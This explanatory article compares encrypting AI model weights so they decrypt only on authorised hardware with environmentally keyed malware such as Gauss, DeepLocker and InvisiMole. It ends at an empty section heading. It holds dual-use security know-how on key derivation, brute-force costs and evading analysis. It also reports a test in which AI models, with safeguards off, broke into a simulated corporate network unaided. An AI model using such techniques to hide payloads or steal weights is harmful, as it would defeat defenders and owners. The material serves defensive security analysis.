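# Encrypting AI model weights so that they run only on authorised hardware, compared with environmentally keyed malware

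## Stolen weights and the idea of tying them to a machine

Hardware binding makes the weights of an AI model usable only on chosen chips or machines. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weight files and enough suitable hardware can run the model. The main proposal for protecting them is to keep the files encrypted and release the decryption key only to hardware that the model's owner has approved. Some malware authors do something that looks similar, which security researchers call environmental keying. They encrypt a program so that it can be decrypted only on the target computer.

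### What the thief of a weight file gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

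Running a model means doing arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, on the user's input and the weights. The result doesn't depend on who owns the file, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because they still have the original.

The thief also avoids nearly all of the cost of training, which RAND cited as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, and computing power for inference, the work of running a trained model. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many employees have to know the architecture, and an expert might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Once the model runs on the thief's own machines,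 the developer can no longer refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account.

The developer also cannot undo a leak. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024. RAND cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Still, weights are easier to guard than much else in an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object, so a company can encrypt them and keep them on a few secured servers. They are also large. Copying two terabytes out over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes about four and a half hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer.

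### What encryption covers

Encryption scrambles a file using a secret number called a key, and the file is unreadable without it. Modern ciphers are strong enough that attackers mostly try to steal or guess the key rather than break the cipher. How hard a key is to guess depends on its entropy, which is its unpredictability measured in bits. A secret with n bits of entropy is one of about 2^n equally likely values. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. The serial number that Windows gives a disk volume has at most 32 bits of entropy, so the same machine could try all 4.3 billion possibilities in under five seconds.

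A cryptographic hash function turns any input, whether a password or a whole program, into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, a small change in the input gives a very different one, and nobody can in practice compute the input from the hash. This makes hashes good fingerprints for files. Hashing can also turn a fact about a computer into a string as long as an encryption key, but it adds no entropy. The hash of a 32-bit serial number may be 256 bits long, but someone trying to guess it still has only about 4.3 billion serial numbers to try.

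Encryption at rest protects stored weights from someone who copies the file but doesn't have the key. Encryption in transit protects them from someone who intercepts network traffic. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends both for the weights of deployed models. Its list for that stage does not include encryption in use, which protects weights while the model is running.

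Weights are hardest to protect while in use, because the model's arithmetic requires their actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed of AI inference. The decrypted weights therefore have to be held in memory, mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with an accelerator, which is the GPU or similar chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. On an ordinary server, an intruder with full control of the software has a good chance of reading the weights in memory or intercepting them on the way there.

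Confidential computing tries to close this gap with hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area isolated by the hardware, whose memory the rest of the machine, including its operating system, should be unable to read. The owner of the weights also needs to verify remotely that the TEE is genuine and is running the right program. The hardware therefore computes a measurement, a hash that identifies the software loaded in the TEE, and signs it with a secret key. This produces an attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what it is running. A key broker remotely checks the attestation and either releases the decryption key or refuses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as changing the condition for decrypting the model from "knowing the key" to having the broker's authorisation.

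Tying encrypted weights to a machine does not protect unencrypted copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme, and that an unencrypted copy left over from training may be easier to steal.

### Four attacker positions

Whether hardware binding works depends on what the attacker already controls. Four positions are worth keeping apart.

1. The attacker has only the weight file. An intruder copies the encrypted weights out of a cloud storage bucket and has no access to any machine that may decrypt them.
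2. The attacker controls the host software. An intruder gains administrator rights on the server that runs the model, and can read whatever its operating system can read.
3. The attacker has physical possession of an authorised machine. A dishonest technician takes an approved server to a workbench and tries to recover secrets from its memory chips.
4. The attacker has influence over the approved software or the key broker. An intruder takes over an administrator's cloud account and edits the broker's policy, so that it releases the key to a program of the intruder's choosing.

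Ordinary encryption at rest is enough against position 1, provided that the key has high entropy and is stored elsewhere. The thief can only keep the file and wait for a flaw in the cipher, a large quantum computer or a later compromise of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this attack under its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later". It is a concern for weights that will still be dangerous or valuable in ten years. For most weights, the delay alone is probably quite valuable.

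Engineers designed TEEs for Position 2. In the threat model in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, the attacker has complete control of every machine and network resource outside the TEE. This assumption can be realistic even without a break-in, because a developer often runs its model in a cloud provider's data centre or on a customer's premises, where somebody else owns the host. The host's administrator may be someone the developer would rather not trust with the weights.

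Physical possession is harder to defend against, and the top two of RAND's five security levels for weights call for TEEs with protection against physical attack. In position 4, the weights can leak even if the hardware works perfectly. If someone slips malicious code into the inference program before the owner approves it, the measurement will match, the attestation will be accurate, and the key broker will release the key to a program that leaks the weights.

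The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definitions Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, sets a modest goal. Reading a TEE from outside should be "not an economically or logically viable attack". Because this standard is about cost, it matters how much an attacker must spend to reach each position.

### The price of controlling a host

The price of position 2 has been falling fast. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to an invented firm that does sensitive commercial research, and the institute took five months to design, build and secure it. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a weak route for the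 models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several test conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. But the models had no internet access, and the institute regards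 the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do.

For weight theft, the missing safeguards matter if the attacker is a member of the public using the commercial product, but much less if it is a state with a comparable model of its own. The extra starting access is like that of an insider, or of an intruder who has already tricked one employee, and both are standard worries for an AI company. The lack of defenders is a more serious reservation, because the models never had to move terabytes out of a building past someone monitoring the traffic, and RAND sees the bulk of the weights as an advantage for the defence. Breaking into a network also does not, by itself, open a TEE on one of its servers. The result concerns the earlier step of getting control of hosts, and $168 for that step is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

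The trend in AI-assisted attacks also suggests that owners of valuable weights would be unwise to rely on the host's operating system to keep them secret. As of April 2026, the most any model had managed on the AI Security Institute's test networks was a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended one, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in real AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which relied on a new kind of weakness.

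### Hiding from the analyst, and being useless to the thief

Environmentally keyed malware is also designed for a situation in which a stranger has a complete copy of an encrypted file but lacks the machine on which it opens. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes how the malware derives its key from values its author expects to find on the target, such as a network share, a physical device or an IP address. Cryptographers published constructions for such keys in 1998. An analyst's computer has different values, so the payload does not decrypt and the analyst cannot see what it would have done. The malware's author wants to hide a program from the analyst, whereas an AI developer wants stolen weights to be useless to the thief. The malware's author can seldom put a secret on the target in advance, so the key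 has to come from information already there, which other people may be able to look up or guess. An AI developer chooses the hardware, so it can use random secrets inside the chips and leave the key with a broker that refuses unauthorised requests. The similarity in purpose is no reason to assume that one technique descends from the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic base their design on the trusted computing literature and cite no work on environmental keying.

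## How a program can derive its key from its surroundings

*Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) proposed deriving keys from a program's surroundings to protect mobile agents, which are programs that travel between other people's computers and work there on their owner's behalf. Whoever runs one of those computers can read an unencrypted agent and learn what its owner wants. For instance, an agent sent to search a patent database reveals the idea that its owner may be about to patent.

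Smart cards pose a similar problem, because the person carrying a card must not be able to read its secrets. Card designers use hardware that resists tampering or shows signs of it. Riordan and Schneier saw no equivalent for agents, since "software, unlike hardware, is completely and trivially observable". They assumed an attacker who can read the whole program, controls its state and supplies all its inputs, so the program can keep a key secret only by not carrying it.

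### Testing for a value without storing it

An ordinary "if" test exposes its condition. Suppose a program checks whether it is running on a machine called "pooky", and sends a message if it is. The code has to contain both the name and the instructions for the message, so an analyst can read them without finding the machine. The analyst can also edit the program to skip the test.

The author can hide the name by storing only its hash. The program then hashes the name of whatever machine it is on and compares the two hashes. Unix systems check passwords in much the same way. The analyst can still read the instructions and skip the test, so the author also encrypts the instructions with a key computed from the same name. Skipping the test no longer helps, because the program needs the name itself to compute the key.

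Riordan and Schneier gave four basic constructions. In their notation, N is a number that encodes an observation of the surroundings, such as a machine name or the contents of a file. H is a one-way hash function, M is the hash that the program carries for comparison, and K is the decryption key. R is a nonce, a random number that the program carries openly. The sign ⊕ is exclusive-or, an operation that combines two strings of bits. Applying it again with the same string undoes it.

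| Test | Key | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| H(N) = M | K = N | The observation itself is the key |
| H(H(N)) = M | K = H(N) | The observation can have any length |
| H(Nᵢ) = Mᵢ for each i | K = H(N₁, …, Nᵢ) | The key depends on several observations |
| H(N) = M | K = H(R₁, N) ⊕ R₂ | The author can choose the key in advance |

In the second construction, someone who has M would have to reverse one hash to get the key and two to get the observation. In the fourth, the program's author picks any K and sets R₂ to H(R₁, N) ⊕ K. Because the author can choose the key, they can use secret sharing, which splits a key into n pieces so that any m of them can rebuild it. The program could then recover its key when, say, any four of six expected facts hold, so it would still work after small changes in its surroundings.

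### Choosing what to look for

A program can derive its key from data it observes in a newsgroup, web page, email or file, or on the local network. Riordan and Schneier recommend asking who can see each source, who can alter it and how it looks to different observers.

A source that the program's author can write to is the easiest to make secure. If the author plans to post a random number to a newsgroup, an analyst may know exactly where the number will appear and still be unable to compute the key beforehand. After the post, every reader of the newsgroup can compute the key.

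"Environmental Key Generation Towards Clueless Agents" gives an example in which Alice wants to know whether anyone has patented a smoke detector with a snooze alarm. Her agent has to derive its key from text already in the patent database. It combines each sequence of five words with a nonce, hashes the result and compares it with a stored hash. When one matches, the hash of the five words alone is the key that decrypts an instruction to report back to her. The database's owner can watch the whole search but will learn the idea only if the database already contains it. The nonce prevents the owner from using a table of hashes prepared in advance.

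Riordan and Schneier also described a defensive use, an intrusion detector whose rules stay encrypted until the attack they describe takes place, so that an intruder who obtained a copy could not learn what to avoid. They foresaw malware as well, a "directed virus" whose special instructions would be unreadable to anyone who didn't know which company's network it was meant for. Cheeba, a virus of the early 1990s, had already used part of this idea by comparing hashes to recognise one particular file (Futoransky, Kargieman and colleagues, *Foundations and Applications for Secure Triggers*, 2006).

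### Keys that depend on the time

A program can't safely derive a key from the date alone. A decade has only about 3,650 dates, and an attacker can try them all. Riordan and Schneier therefore brought in a server with a secret S. In their "forward-time" construction, the key becomes available only at a chosen time T*:

1. The author sends the server T* and a nonce R.
2. The server returns the current time T and the value H(H(S, T*), H(R, T)). The author uses this value as the key K.
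3. The author encrypts the instructions with K and gives the program P = H(R, T).
4. At each later time Tᵢ, the server publishes H(S, Tᵢ), and the program hashes it together with P. When Tᵢ equals T*, the result is K.

An analyst who captures the program has P but lacks H(S, T*) until the server publishes it. Sending the server a similar request doesn't help, because the server mixes in the time of the new request and returns a different key.

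A second version uses public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts and a different one decrypts. The server publishes encryption keys for dates years ahead and releases each decryption key on its date. The author then doesn't need to communicate privately with the server, which could even be on a satellite, out of reach of tampering.

The "backward-time" construction gives a program an expiry date. The server computes H(S, R, T*) for anyone who sends it R and T*, but only before time T*. The server acts more like a key broker that checks only the clock, so the program doesn't really derive its key from its surroundings. Riordan and Schneier generalised the idea to a server that runs a small test program for the agent and returns a key that depends on the output.

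Whoever writes such a program has to trust the server's operator, who could collude with an attacker. Riordan and Schneier also considered what would happen if a court ordered the operator to help analyse a malicious program. The server could use that program's P to compute the program's key without exposing the other keys set for the same day.

### Attacks that Riordan and Schneier conceded

The main weakness is exposure to dictionary attacks, in which the attacker tries likely values until one works. Riordan and Schneier wrote that sending an agent through hostile machines makes this problem as bad as publishing a password file would. The attacker can also lie to the program about its surroundings, for example by inventing machine names until the program decrypts. This amounts to the same search, done by running the program instead of hashing the candidates directly.

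They also conceded that an attacker who has both the agent and the environment in which it opens will get everything, but added that "this is often not a problem." That is reasonable for the patent search, because a database owner who holds the matching text already knows the idea. It would be a serious problem for model weights, because an attacker who has taken away an authorised machine (position 3) has both the encrypted weights and the environment that opens them.

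### Why one secret input can stay hidden

Riordan and Schneier gave no formal proofs. Futoransky and colleagues later supplied some, defining a trigger as an algorithm that contains a secret and returns it only when the input meets some condition. A trigger is secure if its code reveals nothing useful about the secret, even to someone who knows which conditions were possible and how likely each was.

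The simplest trigger requires the input to equal one random string b. A program might store H(b) beside a secret encrypted with b, which is the first construction in the table above. Futoransky and colleagues point out that this may not be secure even if H is one-way, because one-wayness only means that nobody can recover the whole input. A function that hashed half its input and output the other half unchanged could still be one-way, but it would reveal half the key. Their design replaces the stored hash with a block of zeros encrypted under b, which is enough for the program to recognise the right key. They prove that anyone who could learn something about the secret from the stored data could also break the cipher.

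The paper also describes secure triggers for some more complex conditions. One opens when certain bits of a long input have the right values, and hides both the values and their positions. Another requires several secret strings to appear somewhere in the input, but someone who has found some of the strings can confirm them before finding the rest. All the proofs assume that the program's author draws the condition at random from a known distribution, which is uniform in these examples. Machine names and file paths are far from uniformly distributed, and the paper warns that applications need "much caution". A trigger also doesn't protect its contents after it has opened.

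Cryptographers also study this question as a case of program obfuscation. An obfuscator O turns a program F into a program O(F) that does the same thing but hides how. The strongest standard requirement is that O(F) should be a "virtual black box". Someone who has its code should be able to work out nothing more than someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Formally, for every efficient adversary A there must be an efficient simulator Sim, with no access to the code, such that the difference

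|Pr[A(O(F)) = 1] − Pr[Sim^F = 1]|

is negligible. The superscript means that Sim can query F as a black box.

Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal nothing more than its inputs and outputs do. *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2004) explains that some programs have a built-in secret that nobody can efficiently extract from inputs and outputs, but that anyone can extract from any working version of the code. In outline, such a program takes another program as input, and outputs its secret if that program passes a test that only a copy of the first would be likely to pass. Anyone with the code, however scrambled, can get the secret by feeding the program to itself, but someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs has no code to feed in.

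This trick needs a program that can examine other programs, whereas a point function only outputs 1 for a single secret input α and 0 for everything else, like a password check. Lynn and colleagues observe that storing H(α) is a provably secure way to obfuscate a point function if H is a "random oracle", an idealised hash function that assigns an independent random value to every input. The stored value is then a random string whose only connection with α is that α hashes to it. An adversary given a different random string could notice the swap only by hashing α. To do that, they must already have guessed α, and they could have tested the same guess by running the function as a black box.

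For environmental keying, the right input has to release a whole key or payload instead of a single 1. Canetti and Dakdouk (2008) extended the theory in this direction in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*. Real hash functions are not random oracles, and Wee (2005), in *On obfuscating point functions*, showed how to do without a random oracle under a strong assumption about one-way functions and proved that some such assumption is necessary. The result covers only adversaries who output a single bit. That restriction is hard to avoid because an adversary with a longer output could copy out the obfuscated program, which nobody could write from black-box access without first finding α.

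Even if a program is a perfect black box, someone who has the code can keep testing guesses on their own hardware, where nobody can lock them out after ten failures.

### How long guessing takes

The figures below show how long a machine would take to try every candidate at a billion guesses a second, as in the earlier examples. On average it would find the right one in half that time.

| Candidates | At 10⁹ guesses a second | With each guess 10,000 times slower |
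|---|---|---|
| 2³⁰ | about 1 second | about 3 hours |
| 2⁶⁰ | about 36.5 years | about 365,000 years |
| 2²⁵⁶ | about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years | about 4 × 10⁶⁴ years |

Hashing each value thousands of times, as the espionage malware Gauss does, slows guessing. Repeating the hash 10,000 times has the same effect as adding about 13 bits of entropy. That makes little difference to a value drawn from 2³⁰ candidates, because an analyst can still try them all in three hours. Without slowing, a search of 60 bits would take 36 years on one machine but only about 13 days on a thousand, so it would not stop a well-funded analyst.

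Anything the analyst already knows also reduces the number of combinations to search. Five words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 have 10²⁰ possible combinations, which would take over 3,000 years to search. If a database owner suspects that Alice's invention is some kind of "smoke detector", only three words are left to find, and their 10¹² combinations would take about 17 minutes.

To counter the dictionary attack, Riordan and Schneier proposed deriving the key from three machine names on one company's network, so that an analyst would have far more combinations to try than the program. If the network has 1,000 names, the program has a billion ordered triples to try, which takes about a second at the same speed. An analyst who had to try every triple from a billion names worldwide would need some 30 billion years. But the advantage disappears if the analyst suspects the right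 company and has a list of its machines. Making each guess 10,000 times slower would also slow the program, whose own search would then take about three hours.

Combining several facts helps only if the attacker has to guess them together. Lynn and colleagues give the example of a document behind five passwords, each of which the attacker has narrowed down to 10,000 possibilities. There are 10²⁰ combinations to search if the passwords must be guessed together, but an attacker who can test each one separately needs at most 50,000 guesses. The third construction in Riordan and Schneier's table has this weakness because it stores a separate hash for every observation.

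### Whether AI has weakened the ciphers

These figures assume that no available attack on the hash function or the cipher, typically SHA-2 and AES, is better than guessing. AI models found several new cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, but no published result breaks SHA-2 or AES.

The closest is an attack on AES that Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July. It works on a version of AES-128, which has a 128-bit key, reduced from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that it is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier attack it improves on. It still requires the attacker to obtain the encryptions of an impractical number of chosen messages. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson sees no threat to AES, and finds it perhaps more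 significant that the model found no attack on the full cipher. Aumasson also expects established hash functions to hold, partly because their designers try to leave no mathematical structure to exploit. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that Anthropic's next results, four papers released on 30 November, concern lattice-based public-key standards.

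In the most recent announcement, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm, so they haven't explicitly ruled out flaws in AES or SHA-2. Two details suggest that the problem lies elsewhere. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and one of those, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can run on SHA-2. They also recommend a faster move to these standards, which replace public-key algorithms and would not fix AES.

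As far as is publicly known, guessing a random 256-bit key is still far from feasible. File names and machine names rarely provide such a key, but a chip manufacturer can fuse one into the silicon.

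## Environmentally keyed malware and what analysts recovered

Most malware that encrypts part of itself also carries the key. In *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the methods in use and concluded that analysts can in principle undo most of them, however strong the cipher, because they can find the key in the program or watch the program decrypt itself. The methods that resisted such analysis all relied on environmental keying.

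MITRE distinguishes environmental keying from sandbox evasion, which is more common. A sandbox is an isolated computer, often a simulated one, on which analysts run suspicious programs to see what they do. Malware that evades sandboxes checks for signs of one and continues if it finds none, so it will run on almost any ordinary computer. An analyst can remove those signs or edit the check out of the program. Environmentally keyed malware instead derives its decryption key from a value that its author expects on the target, and it cannot produce the key without that value.

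MITRE's ten examples of environmental keying don't all fit this definition. Pikabot stops if the computer's language is one of several, including Russian and Ukrainian. Winnti for Windows can take its key from the command used to start it. Neither derives a key from its surroundings, so the list overstates how often analysts have found environmentally keyed malware. Nobody seems to have a good count. Asghar and colleagues trained a classifier that flagged about 11% of 200,000 malware samples as using encryption to hide their code, along with 6.5% of harmless programs, but it could not identify which samples were environmentally keyed.

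### Gauss

The best-known case is Gauss, an espionage program that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky discovered in 2012. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections between late May and mid-August. Gauss stole browser passwords and bank credentials, and its code had links to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012), a cryptographer's blog post, called it "run-of-the-mill government-issued malware" apart from two oddities: a font it installed for no obvious reason and, far more interesting, an encrypted payload.

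Gauss copied this payload onto USB sticks. When someone plugged a stick into another computer, a module named Gödel tried to work out the key from that computer's settings. According to *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, the key depended on the location of a folder in which Windows looks for programs and the name of an installed program's folder. Gödel tried every pairing of location and name it could make on the computer, hashing each one 10,000 times before comparing the result with a stored value.

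Kaspersky's analysts had the whole encrypted payload and could read the code that tried to open it. They learned from the code that the target had a particular program installed, and that the program's folder name began with an unusual symbol or with a character from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. The payload was large enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment like the one in Stuxnet, but they couldn't tell whether it did.

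Analysts had learned much more from Stuxnet. Goodin (2013) explains in *Puzzle box* that Stuxnet used ordinary "if" tests to identify its target and left its payload readable, so researchers knew within weeks that it was a weapon against Iran's nuclear programme. Nate Lawson, a cryptographer Goodin interviewed, thought that if Gauss came later, its developers had disliked that publicity and taken care to avoid it the second time.

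After trying millions of combinations of known names, Kaspersky asked the public for help. It published the method, the stored hash values and the first 32 bytes of each encrypted section, which let outsiders test their own guesses. In December 2012 it recruited Jens Steube, the author of the password-cracking program Hashcat. His new program for Gauss ran on graphics cards and tested 489,000 candidates a second. Similar programs can usually test billions a second against MD5, the hash function that Gauss used. Most of the difference arises because Gauss repeated the hash 10,000 times.

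Even so, the search probably failed because the right names were not among those tried, rather than because of the slowing. Someone with lists of a million folder locations and a million program names could test every pair at Steube's speed in about 24 days. The search works only if both of the right names are on the lists, and Karsten Nohl, another cryptographer, told Goodin that "nobody has a complete list of Windows programs". The program whose name was needed may even have been written for a single organisation. Kaspersky and Steube considered asking for names from NIST or from antivirus companies, which collect the names of programs on hundreds of millions of computers.

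Gauss's payload stayed secret even though the malware used the MD5 hash function and encrypted the payload with RC4, both outdated by 2012. MD5's known weakness lets an attacker construct two inputs with the same hash, but that doesn't help anyone find a folder name they have never seen.

Kaspersky's analysts at first expected to decrypt the payload. "The payload will be revealed", one of them, Schouwenberg, said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, though he doubted that anyone would learn exactly which system the attackers were targeting. Ten years later, Asghar and colleagues wrote that to the best of their knowledge nobody had decrypted it, and there seem to be no later reports of success. Somebody may have decrypted it privately; an intelligence agency that knew the target, for example, would have had little reason to announce the result.

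### DeepLocker

IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, demonstrated a different source for the key, the output of a neural network trained to recognise the victim's face. The researchers hid the WannaCry ransomware in a video-conferencing application that passed pictures from the camera to the network. The application only made video calls until the victim used it, at which point the network's output supplied the key and the ransomware ran.

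IBM Research argued that an analyst who had only the neural network would struggle to learn what kind of input triggered the malware, let alone which person would trigger it or what it would do next. It contrasted this with all earlier targeted malware, whose triggers, it said, skilled analysts could find by examining the code or network traffic. SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology* went further and suggested that Stuxnet would almost certainly have escaped analysis if it had used the technique. The comparison with Stuxnet is reasonable, but Gauss's trigger and payload had already stayed secret for six years without a neural network.

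The demonstration showed that the mechanism could work, but it is weaker evidence that analysts would fail to defeat it, because IBM built the program and knew whose face would open it. Asghar and colleagues point out that analysts can watch any program as it reads its surroundings, and an application that keeps sending camera pictures to a hidden model gives a strong hint about what unlocks it. The network must also produce the same key from pictures of the same person in different light and from different angles, so an analyst needs only one good picture of the right person. There are about eight billion people, so the target's identity has at most about 33 bits of entropy. Collecting the pictures would be much harder than testing them, but pictures of a prominent target are probably already online.

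As of 2018, IBM had not seen malware of this kind in use, but said it wouldn't be surprised if some already existed. None of the examples in MITRE's entry, last revised in October 2025, takes its key from a neural network.

### InvisiMole and the machine's own secrets

The InvisiMole espionage group used a much better secret than a folder name, and analysts still recovered its payloads. ESET's *Digging up InvisiMole hidden arsenal* (2020) describes a campaign that began in late 2019 against military organisations and diplomatic missions in Eastern Europe. The attackers encrypted their programs with Windows's Data Protection API, which browsers and mail programs use to store passwords. The API derives the key from the user's logon secrets, and only the same computer can decrypt the result.

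*InvisiMole*, ESET's full technical report by Hromcová and Cherepanov, explains that the malware encrypted its components separately for each victim, on the victim's own computer. Its developers, unlike those of Gauss, therefore didn't have to predict anything about the target. They could use a secret they had never seen, because Windows would apply it for them. But they needed to break in first, and the components had to exist in some form that wasn't tied to the machine before the malware could encrypt them.

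ESET had collected encrypted components that it could not read on its own computers. The analysts could not realistically guess the keys, so they asked the affected organisations for help and had the components decrypted on the exact computers that had encrypted them. Each decrypted component typically led to another encrypted one, and the analysts had to repeat the process. They eventually reconstructed four complete sequences of programs, from the first harmless-looking file to the final spying tools. Only a few dozen computers were affected, so without the victims' cooperation the analysts would have had few other places to look.

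ESET's analysts did not need to learn the key, because the Data Protection API decrypts for programs that run under the right user account on the right computer, including programs the attackers did not write. With the victims' permission, the analysts were in effect in position 2, with enough control of the host's software to decrypt the malware. Earlier versions of InvisiMole were easier to decrypt because they carried a fixed key in the program.

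### Serial numbers and computer names

MITRE reports that the hacking group APT41 has also used the Data Protection API. Many other malware authors have relied on identifiers that were never meant to be secret. The table gives the sources from MITRE's entry on environmental keying and, for LunarLoader, from its broader entry on execution guardrails.

| Malware | What the key depends on |
|---|---|
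| PowerPunch | The disk's volume serial number |
| Second-stage malware of APT41 | The volume serial number, among other things |
| Ninja | The drive's serial number |
| PUBLOAD | The volume serial number, computer name, user name and time since the machine started |
| ROKRAT | The computer's name |
| LunarLoader | The internet domain name of the computer's network |

Environmentally keyed malware has to collect values from its environment to compute its decryption key, so the code that collects them can't be encrypted with that key. An analyst can therefore usually find out what sort of value is missing, even without the value itself, as Kaspersky did with Gauss.

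How much protection remains depends on which values go into the key. If the key uses only the volume serial number, an analyst can try every possible one. A domain name could be harder to find by blind search, but an analyst who suspects which organisation was the target can often guess it easily. If a key combines several values, a copy of the victim's disk may supply most of them. For PUBLOAD, the copy would supply everything in the table except the time since the machine started.

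### Cases from 2025 and 2026

A case from August 2025 superficially resembles malware that runs only on particular hardware. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes a fake installer for GitHub Desktop, a program for software developers, which criminals advertised through Google to IT workers in Western Europe. The installer used the computer's graphics processor to generate the key for its payload. It stopped if the machine had no working graphics processor, and it generated a false key if the processor's name was shorter than ten characters. Many of the virtual machines that analysts use have no graphics processor or one with a short, generic name.

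However, the graphics processor supplied no secret, because the true key and the false one were both written into the program and the processor only determined which one was used. Arctic Wolf's analysts decrypted the routine, which was encrypted with a one-byte key, read the true key from the code, and described the payload in full. The test may well have defeated automated sandboxes, but MITRE's definitions would class it as sandbox evasion rather than environmental keying, because any normal computer with a suitable graphics processor would have passed.

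MITRE revised its entry on execution guardrails in May 2026, and the newest cases in it also use conditions that analysts can read. LazyWiper, a destructive program that Poland's computer emergency team documented in January 2026 after an attack on the energy sector, stops if the computer's name contains "pe-dc". CanisterWorm, from March 2026, uses its destructive component only if it finds the server-management system Kubernetes and a target in Iran. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm, from May, stops on computers whose language setting suggests Russia and can wipe those it identifies as being in Iran or Israel. None of these conditions supplies a decryption key, so analysts could report both what the programs do and where they do it.

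Attackers who write destructive programs may not mind this much. Once a program has erased a company's computers, its purpose is obvious, and the condition mainly spares machines that the attackers want to keep. Environmental keying is worth the trouble mainly for attackers who want the payload to stay unknown after someone finds the malware.

### How the protection ends

Guessing requires only the encrypted file. It works when the analyst can list the plausible values and test each one, which is possible for most names and serial numbers. Asghar and colleagues estimate that American first names and surnames make about 2³⁵ combinations, as a rough guide to the number of possible user names. At a billion guesses a second, an analyst could try them all in about half a minute. If the malware made each guess 10,000 times slower, the search would take about four days on one machine. They also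 prove that a malware author can't design a search that is quick on the target but impractically long for the analyst unless the number of possible environments is enormous, because the analyst can run the same search for many environments in parallel. Gauss has resisted guessing either because its missing text isn't on anyone's list or because nobody has yet paired the right two entries.

Analysts who have the target machine, or enough data from it, can derive the key no matter how much entropy it has. ESET got this access openly, with the owners' consent. Sometimes an old backup or an inventory of installed programs would be enough, if it contained the right values. A list of folders from the right computer would let analysts decrypt the Gauss payload in seconds, but without that list it has stayed encrypted. Kaspersky's analysts didn't know whom to ask. A malware author who hides the victim's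 identity therefore also makes it harder for analysts to find the one party who could help them.

Analysts can also wait until the program decrypts itself and copy the result from memory. IBM Research traces this approach to the 1990s, when malware authors began encrypting their code and antivirus companies responded by running samples in sandboxes. Environmental keying prevents this only on machines other than the target, because the payload must be decrypted on the target before the processor can execute it. Asghar and colleagues note that malware that fetches its key from a server will also decrypt in an analyst's sandbox if the server gives the key to every computer that requests it.

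A more selective server doesn't remove the problem. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) presents a test of how well AI agents can take apart protected software. Some of the test programs contain no key. They obtain one from a server for each run and combine it with measurements of the machine, so a key delivered to a run under observation should be useless. The paper concedes that the delivered key must still be in memory during an authorised run, where someone able to read that memory can take it. These programs aren't malware, but a malware payload that decrypts on its intended target is exposed for the same reason.

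### What the author gives up

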